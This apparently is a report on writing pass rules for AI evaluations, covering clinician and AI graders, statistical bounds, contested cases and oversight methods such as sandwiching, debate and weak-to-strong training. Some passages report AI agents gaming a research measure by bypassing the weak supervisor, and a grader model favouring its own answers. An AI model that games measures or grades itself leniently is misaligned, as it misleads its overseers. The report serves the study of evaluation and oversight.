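| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Agreement among the three physicians ranged from a kappa of 0.47, between the two independent clinicians, to 0.88, between Afrasyab and the stricter of those two. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to how far outside experts agree.

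All four AI graders were 14 to 32 percentage points more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than both. If the pass threshold were 75% appropriate answers, this set would pass if GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 graded it and fail if either clinician did.

Grok 4.3 is the most promising substitute by the logic of the replacement tests. Its average kappa with the two clinicians was 0.50, slightly higher than their 0.47 with each other, while the other three models averaged between 0.33 and 0.35. This evidence is weak because the 50 answers came from only 33 conversations, and the confidence interval for Grok's kappa with the stricter clinician ran from 0.30 to 0.77. Both tests for labellers also need at least three human labels per case. Afrasyab's labels could serve as the third set, but they matched the stricter clinician's on 47 of the 50 answers, so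 they would shift the panel towards the stricter view.

The direction of an AI grader's mistakes also matters. GPT-5.5 approved 17 answers that the stricter clinician rejected, and rejected only one that the clinician approved. These mistakes raised the overall score by 32 points, whereas an even mix of lenient and strict mistakes would have largely cancelled out. An evaluator should therefore set a separate limit on how far an AI grader's average may differ from the clinicians', as essay examiners do for machine scoring.

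Models may also favour their own answers. GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own answers, while the other three graders approved an average of 70% of them. Part of this gap arose because GPT-5.5 was a lenient grader in general. Afrasyab estimates that about ten percentage points remain after adjusting for that, though the sample was too small to be sure of the effect for this one model. Having only other models grade a model's answers is an easy precaution.

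Deleting text produced some flawed test cases. Of the 33 shortened conversations, 14 could still be answered safely, and seven were not clinical questions. But when Afrasyab looked only at clinical questions with important information missing, the gap between the AI graders and the physicians' majority view grew from 21 points to 29, so the flawed cases do not explain the AI graders' leniency.

Using several AI graders did not solve the problem. The four models agreed with one another (kappa of 0.65) more than the two independent clinicians did. Yet the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the 31 answers that all four models had approved, and the more lenient one rejected about a sixth. If a company asked clinicians to check only the answers its AI graders disagreed on, the clinicians would never see these.

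## Writing the pass rule: sample size, uncertainty and contested cases

Once the hospital has chosen a level, it should write down the whole pass rule before anyone runs the software on the test cases. Otherwise the people who analyse the results can settle each open question, such as which photographs to leave out, in whatever way produces a pass. For the retinal software from the first section, the rule might look like this:

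| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure | Sensitivity and specificity at the operating point of 0.3, with one photograph per patient |
| Comparator | The majority verdict of three specialists who examine each patient in person, fixed before the software runs |
| Level | Sensitivity of at least 90% and specificity of at least 80% |
| Uncertainty | The lower confidence bound of each figure must reach its level |
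| Subgroups | For each type of camera, the lower bound for sensitivity must be at least 80% |
| Contested cases | The software must refer at least 90% of the patients on whom the specialists remain divided, who count towards neither figure above |
| Grave errors | No missed sight-threatening disease among at least 60 patients who have it |
| After a fail | No use on patients, and new photographs for the next attempt |

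The measure has to match the way people will use the system. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models recognise how urgently someone needs medical care. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to pick one of four levels of urgency, it chose too low a level in 2.5% of the clear cases. When it answered the same cases in ordinary conversation, its advice was not urgent enough in 16.5%. Another AI model inferred the urgency from the conversations, so grading errors may explain part of the gap. Even so, a company planning to release a chatbot would need the figure from the conversations.

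### How many cases are enough

Software with a true accuracy of 88% will score at least 90% on about one in three tests of 100 cases. To guard against such luck, the rule can require the lower confidence bound to reach the floor, and not just the score. Evaluators calculate a one-sided 95% bound so that software whose true accuracy only equals the floor will pass about one time in twenty. The simplest formula is:

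lower bound = s − 1.645 × √(s × (1 − s) / n)

Here s is the score and n is the number of cases. The formula assumes that chance errors follow a bell curve, which works poorly for small tests and scores near 100%. If software gets all of 20 questions right, for example, the formula gives a lower bound of 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many tests of 100 questions and found that intervals of this kind, which should contain the true accuracy 95% of the time, did so only 92.5% of the time. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve for large samples.) They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, whose lower bound, with z = 1.645, is:

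lower bound = (s + z²/2n − z × √(s × (1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The table applies both formulas to software that is right on about 93% of cases.

| Cases | Correct | Lower bound, simple formula | Lower bound, Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93 | 88.8% | 87.6% |
| 250 | 232 | 90.1% | 89.6% |
| 300 | 279 | 90.6% | 90.2% |
| 1,000 | 930 | 91.7% | 91.6% |

With a floor of 90%, the software fails when tested on 100 cases and passes when tested on 300. When tested on 250, it passes by the simple formula but fails by Wilson's, so the pass rule has to specify which formula to use.

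Each figure is based on only some of the cases. The hospital's 1,000 photographs include 200 of patients who need a specialist, and only these determine how precisely sensitivity can be estimated. At the operating point of 0.3, the software refers 188 of them, which gives a Wilson bound of 90.6%. It would still pass with 187 but not with 186. Related cases provide less information than independent ones. If the errors on a patient's two eyes have a correlation of 0.5, photographs of 250 eyes from 125 patients provide only as much information as about 167 independent photographs.

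A small test can also fail good software. Software with a true accuracy of 93% would fail a 90% floor in nearly half of 300-case tests. It would need about 560 cases for an 80% chance of passing and about 750 for a 90% chance. A developer who can't test that many cases should expect an adequate product to fail fairly often, but lowering the confidence level to compensate would shift the risk to patients.

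Results for subgroups are less certain because each has fewer cases. In a group of 60 cases, the software needs 58 correct answers for the lower bound to be above 90%, so the example rule sets a lower level for each camera. Adding subgroups makes it easier to pass by luck if the developer may seek approval only for the subgroups where the software passed, but not if the software must pass in all of them.

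### Experts are a sample too

A confidence bound like those above allows for luck in the choice of cases, but the hospital also happened to hire these experts and not others. Suppose clinicians grade a chatbot's answers as acceptable or not, and the share that each clinician would accept varies with a standard deviation of four percentage points. If every grader sees every answer, the uncertainty in the average score is roughly:

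standard error = √(variance between cases / number of cases + variance between experts / number of experts)

For a chatbot with a score of 93%, this gives the following standard errors, in percentage points:

| | 250 answers | 1,000 answers | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 graders | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 10 graders | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Ten graders with 250 answers give a more precise result than three graders with 10,000. With three graders, the standard error cannot fall below 2.3 points, however many answers they mark.

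Radiologists have a standard way to deal with this, called multi-reader multi-case analysis. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Several experts judge the same cases under both conditions, for example with and without the software.
2. The analysis separates the variation in their scores into differences in the experts' general skill, differences in how much each expert gains from the software, and chance in the choice of cases. Since all the experts read the same cases, an unusually hard set lowers everyone's score together, and the analysis allows for that.
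3. It compares the average gain with the noise from experts and cases combined.

In the FDA tutorial *Reader Study Designs and Analysis*, Gallas (2022) explains that the results then apply to the wider populations of readers and cases.

The number of experts can matter more than the number of cases. In *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, Hillis and Schartz (2018) planned a comparison of two kinds of MRI scan for finding tears in the aorta, with an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in the area under the ROC curve. Six radiologists would need 170 cases and five would need 213, but with three, even 2,000 cases would not be enough. A conclusion about only those five radiologists would need 126 cases. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for any claim about readers in general. A hospital with three experts should therefore present a pass as a result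 for those three only.

Treating the judges as a sample from a larger group can change the conclusion. In *Evaluation of deep‐learning image reconstruction for chest CT examinations*, five observers rated the quality of scans. On two questions about full-dose scans, they rated a new method significantly higher than the old one, but neither difference was significant once the researchers treated the observers as a sample.

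Evaluations of chatbots often ignore who gave each rating. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, ran simulations with real ratings to see what happens when the analysis accounts for this. For social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20, the number of ratings needed to show a difference in accuracy between two models rose from 500 to 2,500. Not every expert has to see every case, though. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), 32 clinicians each assessed 25 randomly chosen patients, covering 192 patients in total.

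### Leaving out one expert at a time

A simpler check is to repeat the analysis without each expert in turn. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2026) compared an AI with 17 practising audiologists, who treat hearing problems. In each of 58 cases, the AI and one of the audiologists each consulted by text with the same simulated patient. Four graders, some of whom had also supplied consultations, scored the transcripts without knowing which were the AI's. Two graders scored each transcript, and nobody graded their own.

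On a five-point scale, the AI averaged 4.30 and the audiologists 2.96. The researchers had decided in advance that the AI's lead must hold if any one grader was removed.

| Grader | AI's lead according to this grader | AI's lead without this grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.19 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 2.34 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 1.38 | 1.32 |

The AI passed easily, but the rule tested only which side was ahead. If the rule had required a lead of at least one point, the AI would have passed with all four graders, because the confidence interval started at 1.15, but failed with the third grader left out, because it then started at 0.93. Leaving out one grader also doesn't show how a fifth would have judged. A rough calculation that treats the AI's leads with the four graders as a random sample gives an interval of about 0.3 to 2.5, compared with the published 1.15 to 1.54. The AI is still ahead,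 but the size of its lead is much less certain.

More graders would not settle whether the grading criteria were right. The developers had used the same 21 criteria to train the AI, but the human audiologists never saw them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the source of each transcript does not remove the AI's advantage.

### When a test cannot decide

*Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models plan a lung cancer study better when they can use a library of research instructions and tools. Two experts graded 21 plans on a seven-point scale. The 12 plans written with the library averaged 5.50, and the nine written without it averaged 5.11. This gain of 0.39 was smaller than the average difference between the two experts' grades for the same plan, which was 0.67.

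A test can still be useful when the gap between experts is larger than the effect, because averaging over many cases reduces random disagreement. This test had too few cases. The confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.04 to 0.90, so the library might make no difference or improve the plans by almost a full point. The single-expert ICC was −0.15, so the grades provide no evidence that the experts could tell better plans from worse ones. If the true gain is 0.39, a test with about 60 plans and similar scatter would have an 80% chance of detecting it. Even then, the result would depend on two experts and a single research task. Yao and colleagues rightly treat the gain as a reason for a larger study.

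A pass rule should therefore allow three verdicts. The system passes if the lower bound reaches the floor and fails if the upper bound is below it. Otherwise the result is undecided, and the hospital keeps the system out of use while it collects more evidence. The rule should also limit the number of attempts, because a system exactly at the floor has a 5% chance of passing one test but a 23% chance of passing at least one of five.

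### Five ways to treat contested cases

Some cases remain contested after the experts discuss them. Suppose ten physicians review 100 messages to a medical chatbot. They agree on the right response to 80. For each of the other 20, the same seven would send the patient to the emergency department and the same three would ask more questions first. The chatbot gives the agreed response to 78 of the 80. On the contested messages, it sends 14 patients to the emergency department and asks the other six more questions first. The floor is 90%, and for simplicity the table compares it with the raw score.

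| Rule for contested cases | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 97.5% | Pass |
| Give credit equal to the share of physicians who agree | 89.6% | Fail |
| Accept any answer that the physicians consider defensible | 98% | Pass |
| Require the chatbot to pass them to a person | 78% | Fail |
| Require a pass under each school of thought | 92% and 84% | Fail |

A plain majority vote would give 92%, a pass, and hide the disagreement altogether.

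Excluding contested cases gives a clean measure of skill on cases with a right answer, but patients will also send contested messages. Linzmayer and colleagues set aside 217 of their 914 cases because the physicians disagreed too much, including 37% of the 362 messages that patients had posted on Reddit. Performance on the remaining cases is a poor guide to performance on the contested ones. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested AI models that check whether a source is relevant to a claim. On cases where the AI models used for labelling had disagreed, Claude Sonnet 4.6's F1 score fell from 0.700 to 0.420, and the ranking of the tested models changed considerably. An organisation that excludes contested cases should at least publish how many there were and how the system behaved on them.

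Credit by share keeps every case in the test, but it limits the possible score to an agreement ceiling, here 94%, so a 90% floor is only four points below the maximum. Linzmayer and colleagues also compared the spread of each model's answers over five attempts with the spread of the physicians' opinions, and no model matched it closely. A close match would show that a model recognises the uncertainty, but it is a strange goal for a product, because if seven in ten physicians would send a patient to hospital, a chatbot could match them by sending a random seven out of ten identical patients.

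Accepting any defensible answer is reasonable when both options are good care. The experts should mark every acceptable answer before they see the AI's, because otherwise a single expert's slip could become a defensible answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows the risk of making experts pick just one. It compares ways of choosing an AI model to grade text for toxicity. The usual method, which reduces people's forced choices to one label per item, selected a grader that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several right answers. But accepting any defensible answer can hide a consistent tilt. A chatbot that always chose the least urgent defensible answer would lose no marks, so evaluators should also report the direction of any such tilt.

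Requiring a chatbot to hand contested cases to a person makes sense when experts disagree because evidence is missing, since the person can examine the patient or order a test. The chatbot could meet this requirement by handing over every case it sees, so the hospital also needs to limit how many uncontested cases the chatbot hands over.

Requiring the chatbot to pass under each school protects minority views but may be impossible to satisfy. An answer to a contested message can satisfy only one of the two schools, so even a chatbot that was perfect on the 80 settled messages could not score above 90% with both. The rule works if contested cases are rare, or if the chatbot has a separate setting for each school and the evaluators test each setting against its own school.

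Experts can also disagree about the verdict on a whole system. In *MedSkillAudit* (Hou, Lao and colleagues, 2026), two experts reviewed 75 add-ons that help AI agents with medical research. Each expert gave a score out of 100 and chose one of four verdicts, from "Production Ready" to "Reject". They chose different verdicts for 48 add-ons. When the verdicts were more than one step apart, Hou and colleagues adopted the more cautious one. This is a sensible default for anything that could harm patients, although it lets the stricter expert decide these cases.

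### Separate limits for grave errors

An average lets good answers make up for dangerous ones. Suppose a chatbot earns five out of five for 247 replies and one out of five for three replies that tell someone with a heart attack to wait until morning. Its average is 4.95. Accuracy has the same weakness, as the results for two models in AcuityBench show. The figures cover 527 clear cases in which the models chose from the four levels of urgency.

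| Model | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% | 18.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.0% | 5.5% | 16.5% |

The models are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5-mini rated urgency too low in about 87 cases and Gemini in about 13. Weighting these errors more heavily would separate the two models, but enough good answers could still outweigh a fatal one. A separate limit prevents this. Hou and colleagues use one for most of their add-ons, where inventing a citation or diagnosing a patient leads to rejection whatever the score.

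Zero errors in a test does not mean a rate of zero. If a system makes no grave error in n cases, the 95% upper bound on its true rate is:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

After 250 cases without a grave error, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or about 120 errors in 10,000 consultations. Lowering that upper bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a grave error. A case counts only if it gives the system a chance to make the error. If ten of the 250 messages described emergencies and the chatbot recognised them all, it could still be missing 26% of emergencies. The hospital should therefore include many more emergencies in this part of the test than patients would normally send.

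The rule must also specify who decides that an error is grave, because experts often agree least about safety. This was true of the psychiatrists who graded mental health replies and in the audiology study, where the single-expert ICC was 0.57 for the overall score but only 0.02 to 0.33 for seven yes-or-no items, most of them about safety. The ICCs for these items were low partly because most consultations passed them. The items did not count towards the overall score.

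On one question, graders judged whether the consultation gave appropriate advice about seeking further care. Li and colleagues counted a failure only if both graders objected, which happened in one of the AI's 58 consultations and 17 of the audiologists'. The average marks imply that at least one grader objected in 24 of the AI's consultations and 37 of the audiologists'. If the limit on failures were 5%, the AI would pass when a failure required both graders to object (1.7%) but not when one objection was enough (41%).

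For grave errors, a single objection should be enough to send the case to further experts who don't know whether the answer came from an AI. They will agree more easily if the hospital gives them a list of specific events, such as telling a patient with signs of a stroke to wait, than if it asks them to rate severity from one to five.

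## Judging work that experts cannot reliably check

A pass rule that relies on experts assumes they can recognise a good answer. On some tasks, AI systems have become better than the people who grade them. An organisation in this position has to notice the problem and find a way to check the work without relying on unaided experts.

### Signs that an AI has overtaken its graders

The organisation can start by asking the experts to re-examine a blind mixture of disputed and undisputed cases, as in the remedy for discrepant resolution. If the experts now mostly prefer the AI's answers to their own earlier ones, the AI is probably more accurate than they are. Outcomes can also show this, as when tissue samples confirm a cancer that the AI found and the radiologists missed.

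Experts' comments can also show that they may not have been able to check the work. One scientist who judged criticisms of published papers for Kim and colleagues called three AI-written criticisms of the same paper reasonable, but noted each time, "I am not an expert in this analysis procedure". Labels like these show that a criticism sounded plausible, which is weaker evidence that it is correct than a check of the analysis would be.

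The clearest sign that experts cannot reliably check an AI's work is that its answers expose errors in the answer key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, with numerical answers that nobody could easily guess. Each problem would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of less than $3 each. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected one in every such case. With a pass threshold of 95%, two uncorrected errors in the key would have made Astra fail.

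A contradiction with Astra prompted these corrections, so the procedure resembles discrepant resolution. The bias is probably small here, because two people or systems rarely reach the same wrong number by chance. A shared wrong answer is still possible, since some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems. Chandra and colleagues also ran the full test only once per agent. The Wilson lower bound for 49 out of 50 is 91.5%.

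Faulty answer keys are common in older physics tests. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists traced the causes of 308 apparent errors by AI models across six benchmarks. Faulty questions or reference answers caused 194 of them, and graders that rejected correct answers caused 95. Only 19 were the models' mistakes. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

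After the audit, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. This increase is hard to interpret because the physicists re-examined only the 98 of 202 questions on which graders had rejected all of the model's attempts, and then removed the 86 they found faulty. The model's average number of correct answers fell from about 96 out of 202 to about 91 out of 116, so the score rose because the test got shorter. The result for CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about the physics of materials, is more convincing because the experts reviewed every question. They repaired 29 and removed one, and the model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

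AI can help find faulty answer keys. For *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 medical exam questions: 445 on which the leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve models missed, and a random 60 that all twelve answered correctly. The auditor did not know which group a question came from. It flagged 136 questions, and a second AI reviewer, told to defend the published key, upheld 125 of the flags. At least 59 of these were among the 107 questions that every model missed, and at most six were among the 60 that every model answered correctly. Removing the flagged questions raised each model's score by two to three points and barely changed the ranking. Clinicians still need to review the flags, but the design avoids the main weakness of the physics audit by including questions on which the models and the key agreed.

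Simpler screens also find faulty answer keys. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a manual review of statistics questions that at most one model had answered correctly found two wrong keys in a high-school exam. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flags questions where the key marks stronger models wrong more often than weaker ones. Of the flagged questions, 81% had a wrong or subjective label, compared with 3% of the others. It also found a model that agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. That model may have seen the benchmark during training, so a high score on a faulty key can be a reason to suspect such exposure.

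### What supervision has to achieve

Only experts who can still work out the right answer can correct an answer key. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes scalable oversight as research on how a weaker supervisor can check a stronger AI. The supervisor usually has help from AI. To set a pass threshold, the organisation needs to know what share of the AI's wrong answers the supervisor rejects and what share of its right answers the supervisor accepts.

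Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right. A supervisor who rejects 70% of the wrong answers and accepts 95% of the right ones lets through 30 wrong answers and 855 right ones, so 3.4% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the organisation tolerates at most 2%, the supervisor has to reject at least 83 of the 100 wrong answers.

### Sandwiching

Sandwiching tests a supervision method on tasks that experts can still check. A non-expert who could not do the task alone uses the method to supervise a capable AI, and experts then score the result. Sandwiching gets its name because the AI's ability lies between the non-expert's and the experts'. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) credits the idea to Cotra (2021) and Bowman and colleagues (2022). Bowman's team found that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than the model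 alone or people without it.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, did not find this advantage. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right. They answered 55% of the questions correctly on their own and 71% after talking to the AI. Its first answer was correct for three of each person's four questions, so they would have scored 75% by always accepting it.

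Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (37.5%) where the AI's initial answer was wrong. The overall score implies that they kept the right answer in about 82% of cases where the AI was right. At those rates, supervisors of the AI in the example above would reduce the share of wrong answers only from 10% to about 8%, and would reject about 160 right answers. Even this estimate is generous, because in 20 of the 72 cases the AI itself changed to the right answer during the conversation.

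More time did not solve the problem. In a second experiment, 106 freelancers each researched 48 questions online, for about 20 minutes per question. Those who also received AI-written suggestions for what to check got 73% right, and those who didn't got 74%. Recchia and colleagues also re-analysed the data from Bowman's team and found that people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. This suggests that part of the original gain came from people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferring to the model. That strategy stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question its supervisor can.

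A sandwiching result can support a pass threshold for the supervision method, such as catching at least 83% of wrong answers, if the organisation also compares the method with accepting the AI's answer unchecked. The result applies directly only to tasks at the level the experts could score.

### AI-written critiques and evidence

In the second approach, an AI points out possible flaws and the supervisor decides whether they are real. Studies from 2022 and 2024 found that these critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the AI critics also invented problems. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that people working with CriticGPT, an AI critic from the 2024 work, did no better than CriticGPT alone.

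Planting errors is a convenient way to test a critic because the evaluator knows where the errors are. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, the worst found 30, and together all the systems found 93. In another planted-error test, *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports 71.6% for the best single model and 83.3% for several models combined. Combined critics did better in both tests, which shows that they don't all miss the same errors.

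The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. This matters for medical chatbots, whose most dangerous mistake may be a missing warning. The combined critics would pass a 90% threshold for planted errors even if they missed most omissions, so the organisation should set a separate threshold for each type of error. It also needs a limit on false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

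Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested several kinds of AI help on 1,918 factual statements from AI answers. Individual people judged 75.1% of the statements correctly, and the AI judged 87.7% correctly. The researchers kept the AI's verdict when it was confident and used the majority vote of several people for the other 280 statements. On those 280, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%, so combining them raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people could also see the evidence the AI had found, but not its conclusion, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same statements, so these gains may be slightly overstated.

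Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict made them more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. Evidence alone also helped when the AI was right, and it did no harm when the AI was wrong. In a later round, when people had more practice, they were right 82.7% of the time working alone. The evidence no longer improved their accuracy significantly, and seeing the AI's verdict and confidence reduced it. An organisation that sets a pass threshold for AI-assisted reviewers therefore needs to repeat the test as the reviewers gain experience.

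AI help can work well when people can check it against documents, because a difficult judgement becomes a quick comparison with a page. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied a tool for reviewing court rulings against people who had not answered debt lawsuits. Reviewers who used the tool, which cites the case files, made 62% fewer errors about how much was owed when the lender wrote off the debt, and they worked 24% to 34% faster.

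### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides who is right. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, on the theory that it is easier to expose a lie than to defend one. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, debate helped judges more than consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. This advantage appeared mainly when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge, and was smaller or absent when the judge could see everything.

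Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on 507 people who were not experts in the subjects. The questions covered little-known facts about science and technology, and about half the participants began with a mistaken belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy did not help (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

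This is evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The percentages fit 38 and then 53 correct judgements out of 92, which would give the second figure a confidence interval of about 47% to 67%. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3%. A judge who is wrong a third of the time is not reliable enough to justify releasing a medical chatbot. Debate also did not reliably help weaker AI models judge answers. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance.

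*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. One AI proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another criticised or endorsed it, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. The judge did better with debate than with consultancy in three of five combinations of models, mostly because its rate of accepting wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without checking them.

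This is only a hypothesis because it rests on five combinations, but it suggests a useful test before deployment. On problems with known answers, the organisation can require that the critic outperform the judge, that the judge verify the claims it is given, and that the rate of false acceptances stay below a fixed limit. The debate can be short, because one critique gave most of the benefit and further rounds added no measurable improvement.

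Very weak judges may do better when AI advisers cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' performance by 6.3% on average, but two stronger groups did slightly worse. The results come from one pair of advisers, so an organisation would have to test both formats with its own judges.

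Methods of this kind often divide a difficult question into easier ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that experts may still disagree about some of the parts, such as how much one experiment reveals about whether a different AI system is deceptive. Errors in the parts can also be correlated. If ten conclusions all depend on the same doubtful experiment, checking each conclusion separately won't make the set more reliable.

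### Weak-to-strong training

A supervisor can also train the stronger AI instead of checking each answer. In weak-to-strong training, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, a strong model learns from the imperfect labels of a weaker one. If the weak model's mistakes are scattered, the strong model may learn the pattern behind the labels and become more accurate than the weak model. In their experiments, the weak model stands in for human experts and the strong model for an AI that has surpassed them.

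Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (trained strong model − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the strong model trained on its labels is right 72% of the time, and the ceiling is 80%, then the training has recovered (72 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.6, of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A result of 0 means the strong model is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it reaches the ceiling.

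This fraction is a poor pass threshold on its own. The model in the example gets 28% of answers wrong, whereas a recovery of 0.6 between a supervisor at 90% accuracy and a ceiling of 95% would leave 7% wrong. The fraction is also unstable when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. If the gap is five points, a two-point error in the strong model's measured accuracy changes the fraction by 0.4.

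In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used AI agents to look for better training methods. Two human researchers had spent seven days adapting earlier methods to a task in which a model predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Their best result was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents' success did not carry over fully to other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics but only 0.47 in programming. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics and made results worse in programming. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance.

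Some agents also gamed the measure. On the mathematics task, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and had the strong model choose it, bypassing the weak supervisor. The researchers were able to detect such tricks because they understood the tasks and had the correct labels, and they disqualified the results.

For work beyond the experts' ability, nobody has those labels, so nobody can calculate the performance gap recovered. Using the figure to justify deployment there requires an inference like this:

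1. On tasks with known answers, weak-to-strong training recovers 0.6 of the gap.
2. On the harder task, experts take the place of the weak supervisor. Their labels are right an estimated 70% of the time.
3. The AI could reach an estimated 95% if it had correct labels.
4. Training on the experts' labels will again recover 0.6 of the gap.
5. The AI will therefore be right on 70 + 0.6 × 25, or 85%, of the harder cases, and will pass a threshold of 80%.

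The estimates in steps 2 and 3 may be wrong, but step 4 is the weakest premise. A recovery of 0.47, as in programming, would give about 82%, which barely passes, while a recovery of 0.23 would give about 76%, which fails. The first experiment does not show which recovery figure applies to the harder task.

A strong model may also copy human mistakes more easily than a small model's. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) repeats a warning from Burns and colleagues that a strong model can learn its supervisor's errors if they are easy to learn. Mistakes that experts share are probably easy to learn because they follow a regular pattern.

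The organisation can partly test the premise by training the AI on junior doctors' labels for cases that senior doctors can still judge, and checking whether the recovered share falls as the cases get harder. If the share stays steady, the extrapolation becomes more plausible, but a steep fall would be a good reason not to use the system on cases harder than those tested.

### Consistency checks

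An evaluator can catch some mistakes without an answer key by checking whether the AI contradicts itself. The evaluator can ask the same question in different words, or ask the AI to compare two treatments and then ask again with the order reversed. If the AI picks the first-listed treatment both times, at least one of its answers is wrong.

A consistency check can justify failing an AI but not passing it. Suppose an evaluator asks 1,000 yes-or-no questions in two forms that should have the same answer, and the AI contradicts itself on 120. At least 120 of the 2,000 answers must be wrong, so its accuracy on them can be no higher than 94%, which is below a pass threshold of 95%. But an AI that never contradicted itself could still have answered every question wrong.

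Contradictions helped participants in Recchia's study catch some of the AI's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues warn that this would not work on a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent with each other, or on one that is good at deceiving people. Consistency can also be useful in training. One method in Wen's study rewarded the strong model for keeping the same preference when the order of two answers changed, and it recovered 0.93 of the gap. The researchers still needed labelled test cases to find out whether the method had worked.

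Agreement between different models has the same limitation. In the medical exam audit, at least eight of the twelve models agreed on an answer that differed from the key on 94 questions, and no model gave the key's answer. The AI reviewers rejected the key on only 59 of these questions, so a broad consensus of models was not always enough even for AI reviewers to overturn it.

### Proof, experiment and outcome

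Some work can be judged by a better standard than expert opinion. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks every step. Chandra and colleagues list the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, among those that AI agents have solved, and OpenAI released a formal proof of it in September 2026. The pass threshold for such a proof is whether the checker accepts it, so no panel has to vote. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, because a small slip in a definition could result in a valid proof of a different and much easier theorem.

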